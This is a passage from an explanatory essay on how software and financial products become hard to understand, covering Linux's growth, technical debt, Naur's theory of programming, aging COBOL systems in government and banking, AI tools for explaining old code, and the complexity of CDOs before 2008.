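The last figure covers every line of every file. The three other tools that sk tried gave between 40.4 and 42.6 million lines, because they count different kinds of files as code.

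The number of contributors to the Linux kernel has grown too. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* gives 389 developers for a release in early 2005 and 1,150 for one in 2009. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 2,141 for the February 2026 release, including 333 first-time contributors. Release 7.2 in August had a record 2,652, according to BayLibre (2026), a company that contributes to the kernel.

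Godfrey and Tu had expected Linux to grow more slowly as it got larger, especially since many of its developers were volunteers whom nobody could order to tidy up. Instead, its growth sped up. Leaving out comments and blank lines, they found that this formula closely matched its size X days after version 1.0:

Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

According to this curve, Linux was gaining about 250 lines a day at the start and about 1,150 a day by January 2000. Extended to the end of June 2026, the curve gives 32.3 million lines. One of sk's tools counted 28.0 million lines at that date, in the same two kinds of file that Godfrey and Tu counted. Growth has therefore fallen somewhat behind the curve, but the kernel has still gained far more lines per day since 2000 than it was gaining at that time.

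Godfrey and Tu's explanation is that most of the code consists of largely independent parts. Device drivers made up more than 60 percent of the kernel in 2000, and someone can write a driver for a network card without reading the one for a sound card. Much of the rest supports particular processors, and building a working kernel for one machine takes only about 15 to 50 percent of the source files. The parts that nearly every machine needs, such as memory management, were tiny by comparison.

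Drivers still account for most of the growth. The largest, for AMD graphics chips, has about 6.35 million lines, many of them generated automatically to list hardware details. Linux is a good example of Simon's near-decomposability. Adding a driver need not make the memory manager harder to understand if the two don't depend on each other.

The Linux result is evidence against the idea that growth must slow, but not against the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. After decades of tests on open-source programs, those two laws have the most support, and researchers still disagree about many of the others. The law of increasing complexity is hard to test because the result depends on how researchers measure complexity. In Linux, for example, the average function (a named piece of code) has become simpler, mainly because programmers have added many small ones. But a reader may then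 have to follow more calls from one function to another. Researchers have found that most changes to open-source programs fall in a small part of the code, so a maintainer who knows those parts well can do a lot without knowing the rest.

The original evidence for the laws was thin. Belady and Lehman based their formulas on 21 observations of one system and warned readers to interpret them with care. Shape of Code's *Lehman ‘laws’ of software evolution* (2019) argues that the data attracted attention because no other public dataset of its kind existed, and that it would be ignored today. Lehman and colleagues later found similar patterns in a financial program that grew from 977 to 2,699 modules, but claimed only that this evidence did not contradict the laws. The laws are best read as tendencies that people can resist by dividing a program well and spending time on its structure.

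### Technical debt

Programmers often call the consequences of putting off this work technical debt. The American programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing investments. He wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt helps a team finish sooner, provided they soon repay it by rewriting the code. The interest is the extra time they spend working with the imperfect code before they rewrite it.

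Suppose an online shop has to add 20 percent sales tax to its prices. A programmer could write one module that calculates the tax, or multiply by 1.2 in each of the five places where the tax is applied: the basket, the invoice, the receipt, the refund and the accounts. The hours below are invented.

| Task | Tax module | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Write the first version | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Raise the rate to 21 percent | 1 hour | 3 hours |
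| Exempt books | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Charge foreign customers their own country's rate | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | 13 hours | 22 hours |

To raise the tax rate, a programmer who inherits the shortcut has to find every 1.2 in the code and work out what it means, since one of them might be a 20 percent charge for gift wrapping. Exempting books means adding a check in all five places for what the customer is buying. When the shop starts selling abroad, the programmer has to make each country's rate work with five copies of the rule about books.

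The shortcut saved five hours at first and added fourteen later. But if the shop had closed after the rate rise, the shortcut would have been the better choice, taking four hours in all against seven for the module. The programmer could also have cleared the debt at that point by moving the tax into a module. If the move had taken seven hours, all the work together would have taken 17.

Today, "technical debt" usually means knowingly writing worse code to save time. Cunningham, who meant something else by it, explained in 2009 that he had never favored writing code poorly. He thought a team should write code that reflects its best current understanding of the problem, even if incomplete, and rewrite the code as it learns more.

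Even the programmer who wrote the tidy tax module could run up debt in Cunningham's sense. The module might work out the tax from the price alone, which was reasonable when every customer paid the same rate. Once the shop sells abroad, the team knows that tax also depends on the country. If they patch the module instead of rewriting it, the code no longer matches what they know. Programmers use the term comprehension debt for the opposite mismatch, in which people know too little about code they already have.

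### What the authors of a compiler knew

Rewriting code to match what a team has learned requires someone who knows why the code is written as it is. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that this knowledge is the main thing programmers produce, and that the code and its documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how the program relates to the activity it serves, why each part is written as it is, and how best to change it to meet a new request.

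In Naur's main example, Group A had written a compiler that worked well. Group B wanted to extend the language slightly and run the compiler on a different computer. Group A gave them the code with notes, a long written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

When Group B proposed how to add the new features, Group A saw at once that several major proposals ignored possibilities that the compiler's structure already offered and its documentation discussed at length. Group B had planned patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity, while Group A could suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without Group A's help. About ten years later, Group A's members could still make out the original structure, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

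Naur thought that no document could fully pass on such a theory, because part of it is the ability to see that a new problem resembles one the program already solves. No list of rules can cover every such resemblance. He therefore wanted newcomers to work closely with people who already had the theory. He called a program dead once the team that had its theory had broken up, even if it still produced useful results. He thought rebuilding the theory from documents alone was strictly impossible, and advised giving the problem to a new team that would start afresh.

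The compiler is one case, and Naur relied on the judgment of its original authors, who were likely to prefer their own design. Group B may also have been less skilled or more rushed. But they had unusually good documents and still missed what the authors saw immediately, which is hard to explain if the documents contained everything that mattered.

### How many people would have to leave

If the understanding of a program is in its programmers' heads, it matters how many of them understand it. One measure of this is a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) for the project to stall. Guilherme Avelino, Leonardo Passos and colleagues estimated truck factors in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016).

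Researchers examined 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They estimated each file's main authors from who had created it and how often each person had changed it. They then removed developers from the list of authors one at a time, starting with whoever was a main author of the most files, until more than half the files had no author left. In 65 percent of projects, removing just one or two people was enough. For Linux it took dozens, still a small fraction of its contributors.

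The method infers who understands a file from who wrote it, so it misses people who know the file well from reviewing or using it. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers, 84 percent of those who gave usable answers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but only 53 percent agreed at least partly with the truck factor itself.

A later study by Avelino and others examined what happens when such people leave. Of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 315 had at some point lost all the developers they depended on. In 128 of these, or 41 percent, new developers took over and the project survived. The new developers most often stepped in because they used the program themselves, so they would already have known something about what it was for.

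These cases count against Naur's pessimism, though less against his exact claim. Besides reading documents, a new maintainer can run the program, change something and see what breaks, and ask its users. But a project's survival does not mean that its new developers understood the code as well as the old ones had, and in most of the abandoned projects nobody took over.

Before anyone leaves, teams can also make understanding easier to recover later. A test for the online shop might check that a ten-dollar book costs ten dollars, so that a newcomer who accidentally taxes it finds out before customers do. Programmers can give prices with and without tax different types, which are labels the compiler checks, so that code adding one to the other won't compile. They can also refactor the program, improving its structure without changing what it does, for instance by collecting the five tax calculations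 into one module. These methods take time that could have gone into new features. And a test can show a newcomer that books are exempt from tax, but not why, and it catches only the mistakes someone thought to check for.

Deleting code also helps, because nobody has to maintain it any longer. Developers removed more than 140,000 lines from Linux 7.1, including support for a processor from 1989.

Belady and Lehman thought that the owners of an aging program would eventually find it cheaper to replace it than to keep changing it. Organizations that still run old COBOL programs face this choice. Programmers who write a replacement must still work out what people rely on the old program to do, because the new one has to do the same. Around 2000, the maintainers of the programming language Perl felt that its core program had become almost impossible to maintain. One of them, Chip Salzenberg, said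 that newcomers needed "indoctrination in all the mysteries" before they could change much without breaking more than they added. He set out to rewrite the core, but his version never replaced the old one, which programmers still maintain.

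## COBOL systems in government and banking

Many of the oldest programs that organizations still depend on are written in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), which a committee designed in 1959 for work such as payroll and billing. According to Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down*, the US Social Security Administration reported in 2014 that it was running about 60 million lines of COBOL, and the Bank of New York Mellon had 343 million lines in 2012. Route Fifty's *Government runs on a 64-year-old language. Could AI help change that?* (2023) cites a survey that put the world total at 800 billion lines, though the company behind the survey, Micro Focus, sold COBOL software.

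These programs usually run on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions reliably. IBM still makes new mainframes, and people still learn and write COBOL.

### Why the rules ended up in the code

Banks and benefits agencies mostly do the same simple things to many records. Every night, a mainframe might go through millions of accounts in order, add interest to each and prepare the statements. COBOL suits this work because the programmer defines each field in a record, such as a nine-digit account number or an eight-digit balance, and the program then works through the file one record at a time.

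COBOL also handles money as decimal digits. Many other languages normally store fractions in binary, which cannot represent ten cents exactly. A program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 this way gets 0.30000000000000004. Programmers can avoid the problem in any language, but in COBOL they seldom have to think about it.

COBOL instructions resemble English, so a program might contain the line SUBTRACT TAX FROM PAY. In *Built to Last*, Bunk's excerpt from an essay by the historian Mar Hicks, retired programmer Pam Foltz said that almost anyone with a decent grasp of programming could understand how a good COBOL system worked, even if someone else had built it decades earlier.

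Understanding how a program works is different from knowing why it works that way. Suppose a hypothetical pension program adds 3 percent to the payments of everyone who retired from department 47 before July 1983. A court settlement may have required the increase, or a programmer may have added it temporarily to offset a mistake in another program that someone has since corrected. The agency has to keep the rule in the first case and should delete it in the second, but the code looks the same in both.

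The person who first wrote a rule into a COBOL program could have explained it. If that person has retired and nobody kept the memo explaining the rule, the code is the only record that the rule exists, and it doesn't include the reason. More understanding is lost over time because legislators, courts and managers keep changing what the program has to do. Wisconsin's unemployment system had about 8.6 million lines of code by 2020, after some 50 years of changes.

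### Old programs on new machines

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, asked each of 24 agencies to name the three systems it most needed to modernize. For its July 2025 report, *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, GAO scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, including age, running costs, security risks and programming language. Of the 11 systems with the highest scores, eight used outdated languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies could not fix without modernizing. Together, the 11 systems cost about $754 million a year to run.

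Five of the systems were more than 50 years old.

| What the system does | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware | Outdated language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manages defense contracts | 60 years | 2 years | Yes |
| Processes taxes (Treasury) | 59 years | 1 year | Yes |
| Supports clinics and patient administration | 55 years | 1 year | Yes |
| Processes taxes (Treasury) | 51 years | 6 months | Yes |
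| Supports radiation monitoring | 51 years | 16 years | No |

In the first four, the agencies had kept old programs running on nearly new machines, but people who can work on those programs are scarce. Both Treasury systems use COBOL and assembly language, which is close to the processor's instructions and harder to read than COBOL. Fewer and fewer programmers know either language.

The scores rely on what agencies reported about systems they had nominated themselves. GAO did not test whether staff could explain their programs, so its ranking shows where understanding may be at risk but does not measure how much of it agencies have lost.

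Modernization has been slow. GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three, at the Department of Defense, the Office of Personnel Management and the Small Business Administration. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to finish its system in 2035. Agencies had done better on the full list of 65 systems from which GAO chose the ten, completing 28 and starting on another 34.

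Only three of the 11 systems in the new audit had a complete modernization plan, meaning one that set milestones, described the work and covered what would happen to the old system. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring such plans, but noted that Congress had not acted by February 2026. That April, three members of the House introduced the Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026. The bill would give agencies a year to list their old systems and two years to plan what to do about them, according to PolicyRisk's *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*. MeriTalk's *House Bill Takes Aim at Cutting Federal Agency Legacy IT Tech* reports that the bill included no new money. It was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8408 (119th)*. A 2023 Senate version cleared committee but never became law.

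### New Jersey asks for COBOL programmers

In the first week of the coronavirus emergency in 2020, unemployment claims in New Jersey rose by 1,600 percent, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Remember COBOL*. The state's systems could not handle the volume. In early April, Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL and said some of the systems were more than 40 years old. Many people blamed the language for the failure.

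Hicks disagreed. The essay argues that New Jersey's COBOL programs held up, and that the trouble came from the website where people filed their claims, which used Java, a much newer language. Wired's *Can’t File for Unemployment?* (2020) made the same point from screenshots of the website, in which the error messages were related to Java. People may have been getting stuck before their claims reached any COBOL at all. The founder of COBOL Cowboys, a company of veteran programmers, said in Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* that New Jersey's mainframe had processed every claim it received. According to Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), the state never hired any COBOL developers. (Ad Hoc sells website design to governments, so it had reason to prefer this diagnosis.)

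Hicks thought that governments had neglected their systems and then blamed the language. A commenter in zamboni's *Built To Last* (2020), a forum discussion of the essay, quoted Hicks's line that maintaining these systems meant "paying for people, not just for products". On this view, a 40-year-old program is like a 40-year-old bridge, which can be safe if someone inspects and repairs it. The Nebraska Office of the CIO's *Legacy Attitudes* (2021) also blamed neglect by the states more than COBOL.

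Florida's experience also supports Hicks's argument. The state had already replaced its COBOL benefit system but still had to go back to accepting paper forms, as IEEE Spectrum's *COBOL Programmers Answer Call* reported.

People could not file because of the website, but the wait afterwards was partly due to states having to change their rules. The CARES Act, the federal relief law of March 2020, extended benefits to gig workers and other self-employed people, whom the existing programs were designed to turn away. Every state had to find and change the relevant code, and the states that still used COBOL did not have enough people who could do it.

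Old software also influenced the law. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) reports that many policymakers wanted to pay unemployed people a larger share of their former wages. They knew that state systems would take too long to adapt, so they added a flat $600 a week for everyone. As a result, most recipients received more in benefits than they had earned at work. Navarrete's source for the policymakers' reasoning is a congressional adviser who worked on the policy.

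### The price of late payments

Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, tried to estimate what the old systems cost the economy. Twenty-eight states still used COBOL in their benefit systems in 2020, and 22 did not. Navarrete compared changes in credit and debit card spending between the two groups, using records covering about 10 percent of the country's card spending.

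Spending in the two groups of states moved together until the national emergency began on March 13. It then fell everywhere but recovered more slowly in the COBOL states, where the drop over the rest of the year was 4.1 percentage points larger. Some of that gap was unrelated to unemployment benefits. People in COBOL states, which tended to vote Democratic, were more cautious about the virus and stayed home more. When Navarrete adjusted for the Republican share of the 2016 vote, the gap shrank to 2.8 points. Adjusting for poverty, education and three other differences between the states brought it to 2.6.

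Late payments are the most likely link. From June to December 2020, states on average made about 19 percent of first payments more than 70 days after receiving the claim. After Navarrete's adjustment for voting, this share rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had made slightly fewer payments this late. Their systems were adequate for an ordinary year but fell behind when claims surged and the rules changed at the same time.

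In Wisconsin, some of the delay came from claims that the system rejected and a person then had to handle. There were more than 250,000 of these in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. The unit responsible grew from 16 people to 140. In June it was still working through claims from March.

Navarrete converted the 2.8 points to dollars by multiplying them by normal spending in the COBOL states on the kinds of things people buy with cards. His result implies that this spending was about $4.3 trillion a year, so a 2.8 percent loss would be about $120 billion a year. The total depends heavily on which months are included. Navarrete counted only the four months in which the $600 supplement was available and got $40 billion. Counting from March 13 to the end of the year would have given about $97 billion. Larson (2026), in *Don't Inhale*, a magazine column that calls COBOL the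 asbestos of programming languages, repeats a rough estimate of $105 billion.

Even the 2.8 points look large for the delays that Navarrete measured. He cites another study that found the $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7 percent, and it seems unlikely that a somewhat larger share of late payments could reduce spending by nearly as much. His figures leave out some of the harm, such as the time people spent trying to file and the people who gave up. When unemployed people spend less, other people's incomes also fall. But the COBOL states may have differed in some other way that Navarrete did not adjust for.

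The estimate also can't show whether COBOL itself was to blame. Navarrete used COBOL as a sign that a state had not modernized its system, and he says that such states may also have had worse websites or older mainframes. If a state had kept COBOL but paid for a good website and enough programmers, as Hicks recommends, Navarrete would still have grouped it with New Jersey.

Navarrete thinks modernizing would have been cheap by comparison. Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 that could cost up to $16.5 million, and at that price all 28 states could have modernized for less than $500 million. But he assumes that Wisconsin's project would stay within its budget and that larger states could modernize for the same price. Both assumptions are doubtful given the history of such projects.

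### When the replacement fails

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts. In the fourth, it bought a commercial system and installed it at five medical centers, then stopped further installations in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system was not meeting their expectations. GAO reported that most users at those five sites were still dissatisfied in 2025, though less so than before. By then the department had installed the system at a sixth center and announced plans for four more.

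The British bank TSB went further and moved nearly all its customers at once. TSB had once belonged to Lloyds Banking Group and kept paying to use Lloyds's computer systems after the two separated. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and had its own technology company, SABIS, build a replacement based on the system Sabadell used in Spain. TSB switched over on the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018.

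The customers' data arrived safely, but the new system began to fail immediately. The failures affected all of TSB's branches and a large proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and made online, mobile and telephone banking unreliable. TSB did not get back to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in compensation. In 2022 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it a further £48.65 million for failing to organize and control the project properly and to manage the risks of relying on SABIS.

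TSB's board had asked the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. The firm concluded in 2019 that the new system was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. The system was supposed to share its work between two data centers, but the performance tests had covered only one. The investigators also criticized the board for accepting a new timetable without asking enough questions. TSB disputed some of the report's conclusions.

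None of this happened because TSB had misunderstood the old programs. Millions of people had used the old system every day for years, so its operators had already met most of its faults. A replacement starts without that experience. Tests can supply part of it if they run on the same equipment as the live system and simulate as many customers as it serves.

Replacement can also succeed. The federal agencies finished 28 of the 65 projects on GAO's longer list, and 22 states had stopped using COBOL for unemployment benefits by 2020. But even successful replacements can be slow and expensive. Increment reports that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $750 million moving its main software off COBOL and a mainframe.

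This makes a plan reported in 2025 look very ambitious. According to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025), the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, intended to move the Social Security Administration's code out of COBOL within months. Earlier that month, Martin O'Malley, a former head of the agency, had warned that it was losing the experienced employees who managed its fragile and interdependent systems (Office of Rep. Larson, *‘A disruptive effect’*, 2025). A team rewriting the code would have needed to consult those employees more than anyone else.

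An agency can reduce the risk by changing one piece at a time. If a new piece fails, the agency can put the old one back while the rest of the system keeps working. New Jersey later took this approach with its unemployment system, which the Heldrich Center's *New Jersey’s Worker centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (2023) describes as "small fixes for big gains". The approach requires places where the program divides cleanly, and these may be difficult to find after decades of hurried changes.

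### Asking AI what the old code does

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can read COBOL and describe it in plain English. This could help a new programmer find her way around millions of lines of code that nobody has time to read.

*Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which language models wrote line-by-line comments for a health records system in MUMPS, a language from the 1960s, and for a set of programs in IBM mainframe assembly language. Human reviewers found the comments generally complete, useful and free of invented claims, though the models had more trouble with the assembly language. None of the automatic measures tested for identifying bad comments matched the reviewers' judgments well. An agency already short of people who can read the old language would therefore still need them to check the comments.

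In *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025), Lei, Liu and colleagues had two AI agents work together to explain code from 14 open-source COBOL projects, so that each explanation could draw on information from elsewhere in the project. Compared with a simpler method, the explanations scored 12.67 and 18.59 percent higher on two measures of how closely their wording matched a reference text, but only 0.62 percent higher on a third measure, which compares meaning. Even an explanation that closely resembles the reference can get an important detail wrong, such as whether a rule applies before or after July.

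A translation of a program is easier to check than an explanation of it, because a programmer can run the old and new versions and compare the results. IBM sells a tool that uses a language model to translate COBOL into Java. In *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (2025), Hans and other IBM researchers acknowledged that customers could not trust the translations without checking them, and that checking by hand took a lot of work. They built a system that automates some of this checking. It analyzes the COBOL to find inputs that make the program take different paths, records what the program does with each input, and tests whether the Java does the same.

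Such a system might test the pension program with one person who retired from department 47 in June 1983 and another who retired in July. If the Java version added the extra 3 percent to both pensions, the test would catch the mistake. But if the Java results matched the COBOL results, the translation would pass, whether or not the agency still owed anyone the money. Because the test treats the old program's results as correct, it can't catch errors that the translation reproduces from the COBOL.

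The companies that sell these tools are more optimistic. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, could do much of the work of exploring an old COBOL system and tracing how its parts depend on one another, letting organizations modernize in quarters instead of years. IBM's share price fell about 13 percent that day. Investors took the claim seriously, but their reaction isn't evidence that anyone had tested the tool on a system like Wisconsin's. IBM also has a commercial interest, since it sells both the mainframes and a competing tool.

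The models in the 2024 and 2025 studies are already old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. They could also help explain why a rule exists, if they are given more than the code. A model could search 40 years of laws, court records and emails for anything about department 47, which would take a person months. If it found the settlement, a lawyer could read it and confirm that the agency has to keep paying.

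If no record survives, a model can still generate a reason, which may sound as convincing as a true explanation. The agency would then have to ask the pensioners and former employees what they remember, or decide what the rule should be from now on.

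## Mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the seller of a mortgage security set out the rules for dividing borrowers' payments among investors in a prospectus that was often more than a hundred pages long. To know what the security was worth, a buyer had to apply those rules to thousands of home loans and estimate how many borrowers might stop paying at the same time.

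A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of mortgages. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pools loans or other securities and sells ranked claims on the pool, called tranches. Investors in the senior tranches are paid before those in the junior tranches, who take the first losses.

### A safe security made from risky loans

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple collateralized debt obligation (CDO). A bank has 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and each has a 10 percent chance of default, so the bank expects about $90 million from the pool. It divides the payments into two tranches. The senior tranche gets the first $80 million, and the junior tranche gets whatever is left.

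| Borrowers who default | Paid to senior tranche | Paid to junior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $80 million | $15 million |
| 10 | $80 million | $10 million |
| 20 | $80 million | Nothing |
| 37 | $63 million | Nothing |

The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, meaning that one borrower's default makes the others no more likely, the chance of this is about one in 1,200. The bank has turned 100 risky loans into a very safe security and a risky one.

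Now suppose that house prices affect all the borrowers at once. Prices have a 90 percent chance of holding up, and then each mortgage has a 7 percent chance of default. They have a 10 percent chance of falling, and then each mortgage has a 37 percent chance of default. Any one mortgage still has a 10 percent chance of default (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 37 = 10). But if prices fall, more than 20 borrowers will almost certainly default. The senior tranche therefore has about a 10 percent chance of losing money, more than a hundred times as high as before. Someone who knew only each loan's chance of default could not tell the two pools apart.

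Banks had reason to think defaults would be nearly independent, because they could pool mortgages from different parts of the country. They also had a legitimate reason to create tranches. A bank usually knows more about its loans than a buyer does, and a buyer who fears getting the worst loans will offer too little for good ones. The senior tranche should pay in full whether the loans are good or slightly worse, so its buyer has less need to know their quality. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a bank can also signal confidence in its loans by keeping the junior tranche, which takes the first losses.

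This protection is weaker than it looks. If the true default rate were 15 percent, the senior tranche of a pool of 100 independent loans would have about a 93 percent chance of paying in full, not the roughly 99.9 percent that Arora and colleagues give. A default rate five percentage points higher than estimated makes a loss about 80 times as likely, though the average loss, when one occurs, is only about $2.3 million of the $80 million.

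### CDOs made from other CDOs

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses an even smaller example to show why banks went further. Two bonds each pay $1 and have a 10 percent chance of default. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing, because both bonds must default, and the junior tranche has a 19 percent chance, because one default is enough.

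Few cautious investors would want the junior tranche. But the bank can combine it with the junior tranche from another pair of bonds and divide the result again. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, and the chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6 percent. The new senior tranche is therefore safer than the original bonds, even though it is made from the riskiest parts of two pairs. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

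These results depend on the bonds defaulting independently. If the two bonds in the first pool always defaulted together, the senior tranche would have a 10 percent chance of failing, the same as a single bond.

To see how much errors matter, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each and gave every bond a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years. They assumed investors would recover half their money from a bond that defaulted. In each CDO, the junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle or "mezzanine" tranche took the next 6 percent, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same points.

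Rating agencies grade securities from AAA, the safest, down to C. The simulation shows what grade each tranche would deserve at different default rates. The table leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | 5% default | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
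| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

If an analyst estimated the default rate at 5 percent when it was 10 percent, the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared would look as safe as any security could be, but investors should expect to lose half its value. With the same error, the original mezzanine tranches lose about 8 percent of their expected value, and so does the CDO-squared, which consists entirely of those tranches. Its junior tranche can absorb only the first 6 percent, so its mezzanine tranche has to cover the rest.

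Misjudging how closely defaults move together does similar damage. In the simulation, raising the correlation between bonds in the same pool from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the expected payment on the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared by 25 percent. The simulation also understates the risk, because it assumes that defaults in one pool are unrelated to defaults in another, when a nationwide fall in house prices could damage all 40 pools together.

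The ordinary CDO was much less sensitive to defaults. Even when the default rate doubled, its senior tranche lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payment. Pooling loans and dividing the payments once can therefore produce a fairly reliable security, at least in this model. Repeating the process with the risky tranches left over makes the result much more sensitive.

Many CDOs had this second layer without being called CDO-squareds, because banks made them from tranches of mortgage-backed securities. Many of the underlying loans were subprime, made to borrowers who fell below the credit standards of the government-sponsored agencies that buy mortgages. Subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so analysts had little history for estimating default rates. Of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, rating agencies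 later downgraded 27 to "junk".

A rating estimates how likely a security is to pay, but it does not cover the economic conditions in which the security is likely to fail, which also matter to investors. A company may default through its own bad luck in a good year, but the senior tranche of a large, varied pool fails mainly when the whole economy does badly, which is when investors can least afford another loss. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should therefore have demanded much higher returns from CDOs than from company bonds with the same rating.

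### How many pages an investor would have to read

In the speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, claimed that an investor would have to read "in excess of 1 billion pages" to understand a CDO-squared fully. His estimate used typical contracts, with a 200-page prospectus for a mortgage-backed security and 300-page prospectuses for a CDO and a CDO-squared. A CDO contained 150 mortgage-backed securities, and a CDO-squared contained tranches of 125 CDOs.

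These figures do not add up to a billion pages. To understand one CDO, an investor must read its own prospectus and 150 others:

300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages

Haldane gives this number too. To understand the CDO-squared, the investor must do this 125 times and read one more prospectus:

300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800 pages

Haldane's table gives 1,125,000,300 instead, because it multiplies by the 300 pages of each CDO's prospectus rather than adding them. This in effect counts every mortgage prospectus 300 times. The corrected total is about one three-hundredth of his.

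At two minutes a page and 2,000 hours a year, the investor would still need about 63 years to read it all. The real total would probably be lower, since the CDOs might contain some of the same mortgage securities. Haldane's inputs also imply up to 93.75 million mortgages in one CDO-squared, more than the number of owner-occupied homes in the United States at the time (about 75 million), so large overlaps would be unavoidable. But the investor would have to find the overlaps before skipping any pages.

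So a CDO-squared was too much work to check by reading, even though every page was available. It also lacked the stable parts that make Hora's watches easy to build and repair. Haldane compared structured credit to taking one part at random from each of 1,000 watches and assembling a new watch from them.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

Investors do not have to read everything themselves, because a computer can analyze the loan data. But Arora and colleagues argue that CDOs may have problems that no computer could find in a reasonable time.

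In their example, a bank has loans in many classes, such as mortgages to people in one state with similar credit scores. A few classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but buyers do not. Loans in the other classes default half the time, independently of loans in different classes. The bank packs all its loans into many products, each of which pays in full unless too many of its loans default.

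Suppose a product contains 100 loans and pays unless more than 65 default. If none are lemons, the expected number of defaults is 50, and the product has about a 0.09 percent chance of failing. If 20 are lemons, the expected number is 60, and the chance of failing is about 11 percent. A bank could spread its lemons thinly and do little harm to any product, or it could concentrate them in some products and sell those products at the same price as the rest.

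Buyers can see which class each loan comes from, so they could look for classes that appear together unusually often in a group of products. But if 20 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible groups of 20. Checking them all is infeasible, and the researchers assume that no shortcut is fast enough either. The bank's task is much easier because it already knows which classes to concentrate.

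Codes that protect messages rely on a similar imbalance. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two numbers from 39,888,977 takes longer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on ordinary computers.

A longer version of the paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), contrasts this result with the one in Coval and colleagues. Investors in the simulated CDO-squared err because they use the wrong default rate or correlation. Buyers of the rigged products know the correct probabilities and can see every transaction, but still cannot tell that the products are rigged. In some versions of the model, they cannot prove that the bank cheated even after they have lost their money. The researchers also found designs that a seller could not rig in the simple setting they studied.

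The result depends on an unproven assumption about finding unusually dense clusters in random networks. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published alongside the shorter paper, notes that this assumption is less standard than the usual ones in computer science and may be false. The result also requires a bank that sells many products and has much better information than its customers. Readers of Princeton CITP's blog post about the work, *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, objected that a problem can be very hard in general but manageable for deals of realistic size, and that an approximate answer might be good enough for a buyer. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, replied that real products were probably harder to analyze than the model, but agreed that the team had not studied any real products thoroughly.

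The paper also doesn't show that any bank rigged its CDOs this way. Its best-known real example is a different kind of case, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against a product called Abacus help choose the mortgages behind it. Two European banks that bought tranches lost almost $1 billion within months. If the allegation was right, the buyers needed to know who had chosen the mortgages, which Goldman could have told them in a sentence.

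### Whether complexity caused the crisis

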